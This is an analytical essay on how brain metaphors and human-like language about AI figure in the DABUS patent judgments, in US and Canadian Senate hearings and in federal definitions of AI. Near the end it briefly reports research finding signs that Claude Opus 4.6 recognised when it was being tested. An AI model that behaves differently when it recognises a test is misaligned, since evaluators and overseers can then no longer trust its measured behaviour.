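In Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (May 2026), Brooke Tanner argues that human-like language in laws and policy documents weakens accountability. The phrase "AI makes a decision", for example, blurs the difference between a program producing an output and a person choosing to act on it. Tanner regards people's choices of training data, goals and thresholds as central to liability. Tanner also argues that an official who buys a system that can "see an apple" has no way to check whether it works, unlike one who specifies image conditions and an acceptable error rate.

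Tanner recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for AI systems, keep "decide" for people and institutions, and name the organization responsible for each step. Instead of "AI verifies identity", a law could name the contractor that runs the face-matching program and the developer that trained it.

Tanner's evidence is mostly about users. It includes the Eliza effect, named after a 1960s chatbot that people credited with empathy, and research showing that people respond socially to computers even when they know they are using software. Realistic voices and named personas also increase trust. These findings make it plausible that human-like language misleads people, but they do not show that it has led a legislator to write a weaker law or a judge to excuse a company. Tanner claims only that more precise language can improve results "at the margin".

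Recent legislation shows that lawmakers can describe AI in human-like terms and still support strict liability. The AI LEAD Act's first finding is that AI systems shift "decision-making power and responsibility away from humans", the kind of statement Tanner warns about, but the bill then makes developers liable. When California's law passed, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote it, said that AI "has coaxed children into self-harm" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). "Coaxed" presents the AI as the one who acted, but Krell was arguing for holding companies to account.

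## An Australian judgment that described neurons: Thaler v Commissioner of Patents

In July 2021 an Australian judge explained artificial neural networks by describing the human brain, and then ruled that an AI system could be an inventor. His judgment contains both brain metaphors in the strict sense and language that likens AI to people. The case was about credit for an invention rather than blame for harm, but it raised a similar question of whether the law attributes what a machine produces to the machine or to the people behind it.

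### The question about DABUS

Stephen Thaler, who develops AI systems, wanted to establish that such systems can make inventions and that their owners can patent them. In September 2019 he filed an international patent application for a food container and for devices that attract attention. He named DABUS as the inventor and added that an AI had "autonomously generated" the invention. DABUS stands for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience", a name that implies the machine can feel.

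Australian regulations require the applicant to name the inventor. In February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that an AI system could not be an inventor, and treated the application as lapsed. Under section 15 of the Patents Act 1990, a patent can go only to a person who is the inventor, is entitled to have the patent assigned to them, "derives title" from either of these, or is the legal representative of any of them who has died. A machine cannot own or assign anything, so the Deputy Commissioner saw no way for a person to get the right to a patent from one.

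Thaler asked the Federal Court to review the decision. He and the Commissioner agreed that DABUS had produced the invention, that Thaler was not the inventor, and that DABUS was not a legal person. Justice Beach had to decide only whether the word "inventor" could cover an AI system.

### Where the neurons came from

In *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021), Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia began his explanation of neural networks at paragraph 19, writing that they "simulate the way in which the human brain processes and generates information". He took this sentence from the facts both sides had agreed on, so the Commissioner, who opposed Thaler, had also accepted a brain metaphor.

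Two paragraphs later, the judge quoted at length from his own account of the nervous system in a 2016 dispute between drug companies. That account describes how chemicals called neurotransmitters carry signals between neurons, gives the number of neurons in the brain as about 100 billion, and attributes thinking and feeling to the central nervous system. Almost none of this applies to DABUS, which is software and has no neurotransmitters.

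The judge then explained weights, thresholds and training in ordinary computing terms, and said that artificial networks only "roughly model" natural ones. He also wrote that a neuron in such a network acts as both memory and signal processor, although the chips that run these networks usually have separate memory and processing units.

The most specific comparison, in paragraph 33, is between the brain and the design that DABUS extends. One network, disturbed at random, generates candidate ideas. A second network rates how new or useful they are and strengthens the best. According to the judgment, "it is said" that the pair mimic the brain's thalamocortical loop, in which the cortex produces a stream of ideas and the thalamus draws attention to the interesting ones.

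DABUS consists of many networks, each standing for a concept, which join into chains. Its training began with groups of related words, such as "money", "currency", "bill" and "capital". Later, people approved or rejected the notions it produced, and finally it ran without human involvement. The system reinforced any new chain that included one of certain predetermined concepts, called "hot buttons". One of these concepts was pleasure, but here the word labels part of a program, and the judge did not find that DABUS felt anything.

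Much of this vocabulary came from Thaler, and Justice Beach treated it with some caution. He used "apparently" four times in three paragraphs. He accepted that DABUS mimics aspects of human brain function "in one sense", but declined to comment on Thaler's view that it perceives and thinks like a person. He refused to define artificial intelligence, and said he would treat DABUS as an example of it "without anthropomorphising its algorithms". He considered the system only semi-autonomous, although Thaler called it autonomous.

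### Whether the metaphor decided the case

Justice Beach gave three reasons for his ruling. First, "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for the person or thing that performs an action, so it can refer to a thing, as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" do. Second, for many inventions nobody can sensibly name a human inventor. Third, nothing in the Patents Act requires an inventor to be human.

In his article in The Conversation, the legal scholar Tomas Fitzgerald says he believes the brain metaphor mattered. On his reading, the judge used an analogy with human neurons to reason that DABUS could be considered autonomous, and so might qualify as an inventor.

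Some passages in the judgment support him. Justice Beach said he was giving the technical background to show that "outmoded notions" of who may invent should not control the outcome unless the Act demanded it. Later, when discussing autonomy, he referred back to his description of DABUS and asked whether anyone could seriously call such a system just a "brute force computational tool". The judge's second reason relies on DABUS being more than a tool, because if a machine merely carries out a person's instructions, there is still a human inventor.

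The judge's discussion of autonomy does not depend on the system resembling a brain. He assumed that the system sets its own goal, chooses freely between ways of reaching it and selects its own data. A program with those freedoms would be just as autonomous if its design had nothing to do with neurons. The assumptions also don't fully fit DABUS, because people guided its early training and its "hot buttons" were predetermined.

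The other two reasons have even less to do with brains. The first is that "inventor" is an agent noun, and agent nouns such as "dishwasher" can name machines that have no neurons. The judge also noted that "computer" once meant a person who made calculations. The second is that the Act does not mention machines, which is true however a machine works.

The judge came closest to using the brain as an argument when he considered whether an invention requires a mental act, but he argued against relying on it. The test under Australian law is whether an invention would have been obvious to a skilled person, so the inventor's own thoughts do not matter. He added that defining thought as something that happens in the human cerebral cortex would settle the question by definition. If the resemblance between DABUS and a cortex had persuaded him, he would probably have mentioned it here.

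Thaler told the appeal court that most of the technical material was "non-controversial background" and not part of the legal reasoning behind the decision. He had an interest in saying so, because the Commissioner was complaining that the judge had gone beyond the evidence. But none of the judge's three reasons depends on the passages about the brain.

Other material did more to support the ruling. The Act's stated object is to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation, and the judge thought that excluding machine inventors would defeat it. He spent 12 paragraphs on AI in drug research. He also quoted Ryan Abbott's article "I Think, Therefore I Invent", which gives the example of an AI asked to design a better iPhone battery. Abbott later represented Thaler in the British and American litigation. The judge therefore drew on Thaler's side for policy as well as vocabulary,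 although he took this argument from a published article.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky's crime experiments suggested that a metaphor can influence people who do not notice it, so Justice Beach's disclaimers cannot prove that the brain description had no effect on him. It may have made the idea of a machine inventor seem less strange, but the judgment can't show this because nobody knows what he would have decided after reading a description of DABUS as a search program.

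### The reversal in 2022

The Commissioner appealed, and on 13 April 2022 five judges of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously overturned the ruling. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), they held that only a natural person, meaning a human, can be an inventor under the Act. They read section 15 to mean that anyone else's entitlement to a patent must come from a human inventor. They supported this with the history of patent law since the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, in which patents reward human ingenuity.

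The five judges listed the sentence about simulating the human brain among the agreed facts. They pointed out that nothing else in Justice Beach's general account of neural networks was in evidence, and neither was Thaler's longer description of DABUS. They did not rule on the Commissioner's complaint about this, because their reading of the Act had already settled the appeal. In their own reasoning, the judges did not mention brains or neurons, but they did write that the law assumes an invention arises "from the mind of a natural person or persons".

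Their criticism of Justice Beach helps show what persuaded him. They thought he had started from a policy he considered desirable and then treated it as the purpose of the Act. They also identified a premise that was "apparently influential in his reasoning", namely that without DABUS as the inventor, no invention devised by an AI system could receive a patent. Neither point concerns the brain metaphor.

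The judges rejected that premise because it assumed that no person could be the inventor. The parties had agreed that Thaler was not the inventor, but the judges said that who counts as an inventor is a question of law. If someone had argued the point, a court might have had to consider Thaler's ownership of the source code and the computer, and his responsibility for running them. The parties had ruled out the most obvious human candidate before the hearing by crediting the invention to DABUS, not by comparing DABUS to a brain.

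The court restored the deputy commissioner's decision, so the application had lapsed. It said lawmakers should consider "with some urgency" whether to recognise AI inventors, who should own the patents if they do, and whether an invention should have to meet a higher standard.

Even under Justice Beach's ruling, only a legal person could apply for or own a patent. He held that Thaler could own what DABUS produced, much as a farmer owns the offspring of animals. The ruling therefore gave DABUS no rights and was compatible with the kind of law that several American states have passed to deny AI personhood. He set aside whether an AI system might have awareness or a sense of self.

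### How British and American courts described DABUS

Thaler filed similar applications around the world, so other judges had to describe the same machine.

| Court | Description of DABUS | Can it be an inventor? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Court of Australia, one judge, July 2021 | A system of artificial neural networks that "in one sense" mimics aspects of brain function | Yes |
| Federal Court of Australia, five judges, April 2022 | An "artificial intelligence machine", with the brain comparison among the agreed facts | No |
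| US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, August 2022 | An "AI software system" | No |
| UK Supreme Court, December 2023 | A machine "acting autonomously and powered by artificial intelligence" | No |

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit recorded two ways Thaler had described DABUS. He had told the patent office that it was a "Creativity Machine" and a type of "connectionist" AI, a term for systems built from networks of simple units. He had also called it "a collection of source code or programming and a software program". The court adopted the second description and did not compare DABUS to a brain. It gave the last word of the machine's name as "Science" instead of "Sentience".

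American law left less room for argument than Australian law, because the US Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual" and the Australian Act does not define the term. The Federal Circuit said that it did not need to consider "metaphysical matters" such as the nature of invention or the rights of AI systems. It also said that South Africa's grant of patents naming DABUS as an inventor did not affect the meaning of the American statute.

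In the UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the phrase "acting autonomously" attributes more independence to DABUS than Justice Beach did, but it describes what Thaler claimed. According to the court's press summary, the patent authority could not challenge his factual assertions in those proceedings, and the appeal was only about the existing Act. Lord Kitchin concluded that DABUS was "not a person, let alone a natural person", as Law360 reports. Describing DABUS as autonomous did not help Thaler once the judges had decided that an inventor must be a person.

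Comparing countries reveals little about the effect of wording, because each court applied a different statute. The two Australian rulings are easier to compare because they concerned the same Act, the same machine and the same agreed sentence about the brain, but they had opposite results. That sentence was therefore not enough to produce a ruling for Thaler, though the two courts also differed in their judges and in how much they said about neurons.

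### How Australian law journals explain neural networks

Justice Beach's way of explaining AI was common among Australian lawyers. In Fitzgerald's review of law-journal papers, two-thirds of the explanations of neural networks referred to the mind or biological neurons. The Conversation reports that the overwhelming majority of those made a direct analogy, suggesting that AI systems replicate what human minds or brains do. Only three of the nearly 50 papers discussed the mathematics beyond a broad reference to statistics, two used visual aids, and none included formulas or computer code.

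Fitzgerald suggests that many lawyers avoid mathematics and find a metaphor easier, and he argues that these metaphors are misleading policymakers. His figures on how legal academics explain neural networks support the first claim better than the second. The article does not compare the conclusions of papers that use the metaphor with those of papers that do not, though it would be possible to check, for example, whether scholars who liken AI to a brain are more willing to accept AI inventors.

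The Thaler case also does not show that the metaphor misled a judge. Justice Beach explained weights, thresholds and error correction, which is more than most of the papers seem to have done. The metaphor was also widespread and his ruling was unusual, so the metaphor alone is a poor explanation for the ruling.

Official bodies in Australia use the comparison too, sometimes with more care. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?* quotes a definition that describes deep learning, which uses neural networks, as "loosely based on the information-processing architecture of the brain". The word "loosely" shows that the comparison isn't meant literally, but not which features of a brain the software lacks.

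## Legislators and expert witnesses: the hearing transcripts

Justice Beach based part of his account of neural networks on facts both sides had agreed on. Legislators more often hear about AI from the people who build it, at public hearings with official transcripts. Readers can use these transcripts to check whether a senator repeats a witness's wording and what the senator uses it to argue.

The US Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024) records a hearing on 16 May 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the idea that LaMDA was sentient. A second committee volume with the same main title (2024) covers 25 July 2023, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic testified with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The Senate of Canada (2026) published the evidence that Geoffrey Hinton,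 who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave its social affairs committee on 26 February 2026.

The table counts the words spoken at each hearing and leaves out witnesses' written statements. The Canadian column includes the three experts who followed Hinton.

| Word | US Senate, May 2023 | US Senate, July 2023 | Canadian Senate, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Brain" or "brain cell" | 0 | 0 | 7 (all Hinton) |
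| "Neuron" | 0 | 0 | 1 (Hinton) |
| "Neural network" | 1 (Altman) | 1 (the chair) | 2 (the chair and Hinton) |

No one at either American hearing compared AI to a brain. In 2023, Amodei told senators about interpretability research without any medical comparison, though in 2025 he would describe its goal as an MRI for AI models. Two chairs said "neural networks", both while reading out a witness's achievements.

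Human-like language was common at all three hearings. Altman testified that GPT-4 could refuse harmful requests, Marcus wanted future systems to "understand harm", and Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the American hearing, called ChatGPT a "convincing liar". Except for Hinton's testimony, anything these transcripts can show about the influence of wording therefore concerns human-like language and other comparisons.

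### "A tool, not a creature"

Altman's best-known remark in May answered a question about his worst fear. Blumenthal read out an older statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs and advised the senators to think of GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature", one that people have a great deal of control over.

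Marcus told the senators that he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what his worst fear was. Altman then answered that the industry might cause significant harm to the world.

The head of an AI company does not usually warn legislators against thinking of his product as a living thing, but this warning was also reassuring. It was about GPT-4, whereas the statement Blumenthal had read out was about more powerful machines that did not yet exist, so a person can accept that GPT-4 is a tool and still worry about its successors.

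Speakers who called AI a tool drew different conclusions about who should answer for harm. Montgomery said that AI is "just a tool" and that Congress should therefore regulate particular uses of it rather than the technology itself. Altman accepted that companies bear a lot of responsibility for their tools but added that "tool users do, as well". Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, used the word eight times in one round of questions and concluded that the maker should pay. He reasoned that people can sue the maker of a ladder that doesn't work, and that there are standards for making ladders. He wanted an agency that could grant AI companies licences and take them away.

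Graham may not have picked up the word "tool" from Altman, since Blumenthal had already spoken of "AI tools" before any witness testified. No senator repeated the word "creature".

### Images that a senator repeated

Senator Blumenthal repeated several of the witnesses' images when he discussed control. In May, Marcus compared AI systems to bulls in a china shop, "powerful, reckless, and difficult to control". Blumenthal replied that some might call it a bomb in a china shop. His version was more dangerous but, unlike a bull, had no will of its own.

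In July, Russell told the senators that Alan Turing had predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control. He said people had ignored the warning, as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and received the reply "Humanity is currently out of the office". Minutes later, Blumenthal said that "we have to be back in the office to answer that email" and warned of what AI would do if people did not control it. This is the clearest case in the American transcripts of a legislator using an expert's image in an argument about controllability, though the image was of aliens rather than brains.

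Blumenthal also described AI in human-like terms. He said that the term "superhuman AI", which Bengio had used, made him think of a system that could develop a pandemic virus "on its own". He then imagined it deciding, again on its own, that Joe Biden should not be president or that someone should poison Washington's water supply. The hearing contained no brain metaphors, and a legislator rather than a witness gave its fullest description of a machine with intentions.

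Blumenthal's fear of AI had at least three sources, namely constituents, fiction and experts. He opened the July hearing by reporting that people in Connecticut and elsewhere kept calling AI "scary" and were gripped by a science-fiction picture of a machine out of control. He had also read the witnesses' written testimony beforehand, and he said it reinforced those nightmares. The transcript doesn't show how much each source contributed.

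Despite this fear, he did not want to stop AI development. In May he had objected to a six-month pause, arguing that "the world won't wait", and in July he predicted that no pause would happen. He wanted licences, independent tests and an agency to fund research on countermeasures. Someone who describes AI as a machine with plans of its own may support much the same rules as someone who calls it a ladder.

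### Control by whom

When Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, talked about control of AI, he mostly meant ownership. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in July, he said "the true nightmare" would be a world in which one, two or three corporations control AI. He questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had put at $300 million and at least 10% of the company, and brought up Microsoft's reported stake of nearly 49% in OpenAI.

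This worry is different from the worry that AI can't be controlled. A model that did exactly what Google wanted would be fully controllable and still be what Hawley fears. Survey questions about whether "we" might lose control of AI may mix up the two worries.

Hawley's exchange with Amodei also shows a legislator describing a model in human terms to press a company harder. Amodei said Anthropic trains its model Claude on a constitution, a written set of principles that tells it not to generate misinformation. Hawley asked, "do you tell it not to help massive companies make a profit?" Both men spoke of the model as something that takes instructions. Hawley's point was that the people giving the instructions have interests, so the human terms directed his attention towards the company, not away from it.

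### Social media, reactors and ladders

Senators relied mostly on other comparisons when they discussed regulation. At least nine of the 13 senators who attended in May mentioned social media, most of them as a mistake that Congress should not repeat. Their main complaint was Section 230, a law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Altman objected that "this is not social media", because a chatbot helps one person produce content that may then spread elsewhere, but the senators kept using the comparison.

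Hawley had opened by asking whether AI would resemble the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or the atom bomb, whose consequences still haunt the world. Altman said that AI could be "a printing press moment". Graham used the nuclear comparison to propose licensing AI, pointing out that nuclear power can be useful but nobody may build a plant without a licence. Altman suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for global standards. The Democrat Dick Durbin saw a weakness in such nuclear examples, since the US government had been involved in nuclear technology from the first day and was only now catching up with AI.

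| Comparison | Who introduced it | What it was used to argue | Who took it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press or atom bomb | Hawley, May | The effects of AI depend on choices still to come | Altman (press), Graham (bomb and nuclear power) |
| Ladder | Graham, May | People should be able to sue the maker | Altman agreed |
| Bull in a china shop | Marcus, May | AI is hard to control | Blumenthal, who changed it to a bomb |
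| Email from aliens | Russell, July | People have ignored warnings about losing control | Blumenthal |
| Cars and aircraft | Amodei, July | Experts should test models before release | Blumenthal |
| Nuclear bombs as software | Bengio, July, quoting Hinton | Some models are too dangerous to publish | Blumenthal |
| Enriched uranium on sale in supermarkets | Russell, July | Whoever releases a dangerous model should share liability | No one |

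Most of these comparisons are to things that already have a regulator or a legal rule. Reactors need licences, aircraft need safety tests, and the makers of faulty ladders pay damages. Brains have no similar regulation, which may be one reason why American senators, who were looking for a model of regulation, did not use the brain comparison.

The experts and senators mostly agreed on liability, whatever metaphor they preferred. Russell expected developers in effect to defend language models in human terms, pleading that the models have no notion of truth and are "just trying to help". He told the subcommittee, "This is no excuse." In May, Hawley had proposed to the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?", because he thought that agencies usually end up serving the industries they regulate. Marcus thought lawsuits were too slow to be enough on their own. In July, all three witnesses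 nodded when Blumenthal asked them to support a right for individuals to sue.

By then Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 protection. Two years later Hawley and Durbin sponsored the AI LEAD Act, which would make developers liable for defective AI products. Senator Peter Welch, who had also sat through the whole May hearing, later joined as a cosponsor. Graham's ladder comparison is the closest of those made in 2023 to what the AI LEAD Act proposes.

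### Hinton's lesson on the brain

Hinton gave the Canadian committee the only sustained brain comparison. He spent about two minutes of his opening statement on risks and the remaining eight on how AI works, because he imagined many of the senators did not really understand it.

He began with two old theories of intelligence. One held that understanding a sentence means translating it into logical symbols and reasoning with them. The other started from biology. People are intelligent, they have big brains, and the brain stores its knowledge in the strengths of the connections between neurons. On that theory, the meaning of a word is a large set of features, so the word "cat" activates brain cells for having whiskers, being a predator and being a pet.

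He explained that language models combine the two theories. A model learns to turn each word into thousands of features, lets the features of different words influence one another, and uses the result to predict the next word. He compared words to Lego blocks that can change shape and have hands and gloves. Understanding a sentence means adjusting the blocks until the hands fit the gloves. He said computers use a lot of electricity to do this and people use a lot of brain cells, but they are "basically solving the same problem".

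On control, he then concluded that once people realise these models understand the same way humans do, the situation becomes "much more scary", because companies are creating "alien beings that really do understand" and will probably become more intelligent than people within 20 years.

Here the brain comparison supports only part of an argument about whether AI can be controlled. If a model understands language as people do, it may be able to plan and persuade. That doesn't mean it will want power, and Hinton's statement offered no evidence that it would. The danger he described also depends on AI becoming more capable than people, which could happen even if AI is quite unlike the brain.

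The senators did not repeat the comparison or mention brains or neurons. Senator Paulette Senior said she had followed "maybe half" of the opening statement. Senator Sharon Burey asked about extinction, but she cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone by default. Others asked about jobs, regulation, data storage and the testing of chatbots.

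Senators took up a phrase Hinton had recently used on CBC radio, where he said that AI must have maternal instincts or humanity would risk extinction. Senator Katherine Hay asked how the government could legislate for that and which guardrails would make up for the lack of such an instinct. "We don't even know if it is possible," Hinton replied, and he recommended more research. Senator Margo Greenwood later referred to the same idea when she asked the other experts how to keep elements of humanity in AI. Senators said "maternal instinct" or "maternal instincts" five times, and Hinton said it once.

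The phrase is shorter and more familiar than the lecture on features, and it proposes a solution. That probably explains its success better than any special power of words about minds. But it could lead legislators to think they can require an instinct that no engineer knows how to build. Hinton's practical advice was plainer. He wanted companies to test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results, and he thought it should be a crime to release one without extensive tests of whether it encourages suicide.

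His belief that models understand therefore did not lead him to excuse the companies that make them. When Senator McPhedran raised the case of a killer in Tumbler Ridge, she spoke of an AI company's choice not to alert anyone about the shooter and did not blame a chatbot. Hinton, who used to work for Google, partly defended the company, guessing that thousands of other users had equally frightening profiles.

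Hinton also said that people behave differently when they know about a test, whereas an examiner can freeze a chatbot's weights and measure its biases. Freezing the weights keeps the model from changing between tests, but it does not stop the model from recognising a test. Anthropic's researchers found signs of such recognition in Claude Opus 4.6.

### Moral status

Nobody at the three hearings asked whether an AI system might deserve moral concern. The American senators came closest in May, after Marcus said that machines are not self-aware and that people might never want to build any that are. Blumenthal returned to this and asked how soon such AI would be "usable". Marcus said he had no idea, and added that "we don't really understand what self-awareness is". Blumenthal treated self-awareness as a technical feature that would eventually be ready for use, much as the Times in 1958 had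 listed consciousness among the Perceptron's future abilities.

In Ottawa, Hinton repeatedly spoke of "beings", a word that might have led someone to ask what people would owe them. The discussion was instead about whether the beings would care about people. David Duvenaud of the University of Toronto, who had led a safety evaluation team at Anthropic, told the senators that most AI developers hope to "build AIs that love us" and then ask those AIs what to do. He did not think this plan was good enough. Neither he nor any senator asked what people might owe a machine that could love them.

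By contrast, some American states have passed or debated laws against AI personhood. No one at the hearings mentioned the news stories that the sponsors of those laws cited.

### "Still a normal technology"

A second Canadian committee heard the opposite of Hinton's message a month later. On 24 March 2026, the committee on transport and communications heard from Viet Vu, an economist at a Toronto policy institute, and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI. Vu called AI "still a normal technology that can be used badly" (Senate of Canada, 2026). He thought existing institutions could deal with it and that it would not cause mass unemployment in the medium run. He also warned senators about hype from people with a commercial interest in selling AI.

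Ho thought it quite possible that AI would outperform humans at virtually all economic tasks within a decade or two, citing how quickly it had improved. Ten years earlier, AI could barely write coherent sentences, and by 2026 it was writing over 90% of the code at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI and had solved open problems in mathematics.

Vu and Ho gave the senators incompatible accounts of AI, and neither called it a brain or a creature. They disagreed about how capable AI will become, which is a question of fact. Describing AI as a normal technology is also a framing, because it encourages people to expect the usual remedies to work. If Ho's forecast is right, that expectation could be more misleading than a headline about a digital brain.

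### Whether industry sets the terms

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, attributes the influence on legislators to witnesses' stories about AI rather than to metaphors. Leach analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, at which 21 people gave about 15 hours of testimony. The study used thematic analysis, which involves reading the material closely and grouping what people say into recurring ideas. Leach argues that most of the witnesses represented the technology industry, and that their stories about AI's past and future favoured some forms of regulation and made others look infeasible or even anti-American.

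The argument draws on older cases, including one from the political theorist Langdon Winner. University of California researchers developed a tomato-harvesting machine, and an estimated 32,000 people lost their jobs. Many people dismissed the farm workers' objections as hostility to progress because they believed that technologies are neutral tools. Leach suspects that something similar is happening with AI.

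The two American transcripts from 2023 support parts of this. Three of the six witnesses were company executives, and Marcus had founded AI companies. Altman asked for a licensing agency, and several senators endorsed one. When Hawley raised the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Altman rejected its approach and Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Altman also warned that regulation might slow American industry and let China move ahead.

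Other exchanges fit this account less well. Blumenthal and his fellow Democrat Cory Booker dismissed the pause in stronger terms than Altman did, and Marcus, who had signed the letter, agreed that it was unrealistic. The senators introduced the comparison with social media and kept to it after Altman objected. Hawley also proposed letting people sue, which no company had requested, and held to that plan despite Altman's objection. Graham scolded Montgomery for opposing a new agency. In July, two of the three witnesses were academics, and Blumenthal repeated their warnings about loss of control rather than the third witness's.

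Industry may have shaped the senators' assumptions long before the hearings, but this is harder to test. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives had promoted privacy as a matter of personal choice and control in more than 15 hearings of another Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May, the Republican Marsha Blackburn called for people to control their "virtual you" before Altman had said anything about privacy. She may have absorbed this idea from industry or may simply want people to control their own data.

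Leach's material also shows companies describing AI differently to different audiences. OpenAI has advertised its chatbot as a "helpful friend with PhD-level intelligence", and IBM describes AI agents as capable of decision-making. Google defines artificial general intelligence as AI that aims to mimic the abilities of "the human brain". Before Congress, Altman and Montgomery called their products tools. The advertisements are from 2024 and 2025 and the testimony is from 2023, so the language could have changed over time. But companies have obvious reasons to make their products sound more human to customers than to regulators.

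Leach criticizes human-like language too, and quotes Emily Bender's view that the term "AI" makes machines sound like "autonomous thinking entities" and so helps companies avoid accountability. Leach also holds that models only copy patterns from human work and do not learn or understand. This is out of date, because the mathematical results Ho mentioned were not in any training data. A legislator who believes that AI can only copy may not prepare for systems that do more.

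### Stories and expert information

Transcripts cannot show what a senator would have thought after hearing different words. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff came closer to testing this in a field experiment on American state legislators, published in 2023. With a think tank, they emailed more than 7,000 legislators about AI policy and varied whether the message offered a story or expert information. They measured engagement, for instance by recording who followed a link. Stories drew as much engagement as expert information.

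The finding fits what happened in Ottawa, where the senators remembered the maternal instinct but not the explanation of word features. However, the experiment did not test brain metaphors, so it does not show that they influence legislators. Engagement is also a weak guide to belief, because a legislator, or an assistant who handles the email, may open a link without changing their mind about whether people can control AI or who should pay for its mistakes.

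### The words in federal law

Congress put a comparison between AI and humans into law in 2018. The defence act for fiscal year 2019 lists several kinds of artificial intelligence, including systems "designed to think or act like a human", and gives neural networks as an example of these. The act thus presents neural networks, which many engineers regard as layers of arithmetic, as an imitation of human thought.

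The legal effect is probably small, because a system has to match only one item on the list. Another item covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when given data, so a program that recommends films would fall under the act whether or not anybody thought it resembled a person. In 2020 Congress adopted a plainer definition for its national AI programme. It describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. This definition acknowledges people's role but still describes the machine as making decisions, which Brooke Tanner of Brookings would reserve for people and institutions.

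Official vocabulary moved in the other direction on 29 September 2026, when an executive order told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The order did not change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in a note that November. "Super Intelligence" suggests greater-than-human ability, though it is not a brain metaphor. When Bengio warned senators about "superhuman AIs", he meant future systems that people might fail to control. Under the order, an agency would use a similar term for a program that sorts its mail. A court deciding whether a law covered that program would still apply the old definition, but a member of the public reading the agency's notice would see only the new name.
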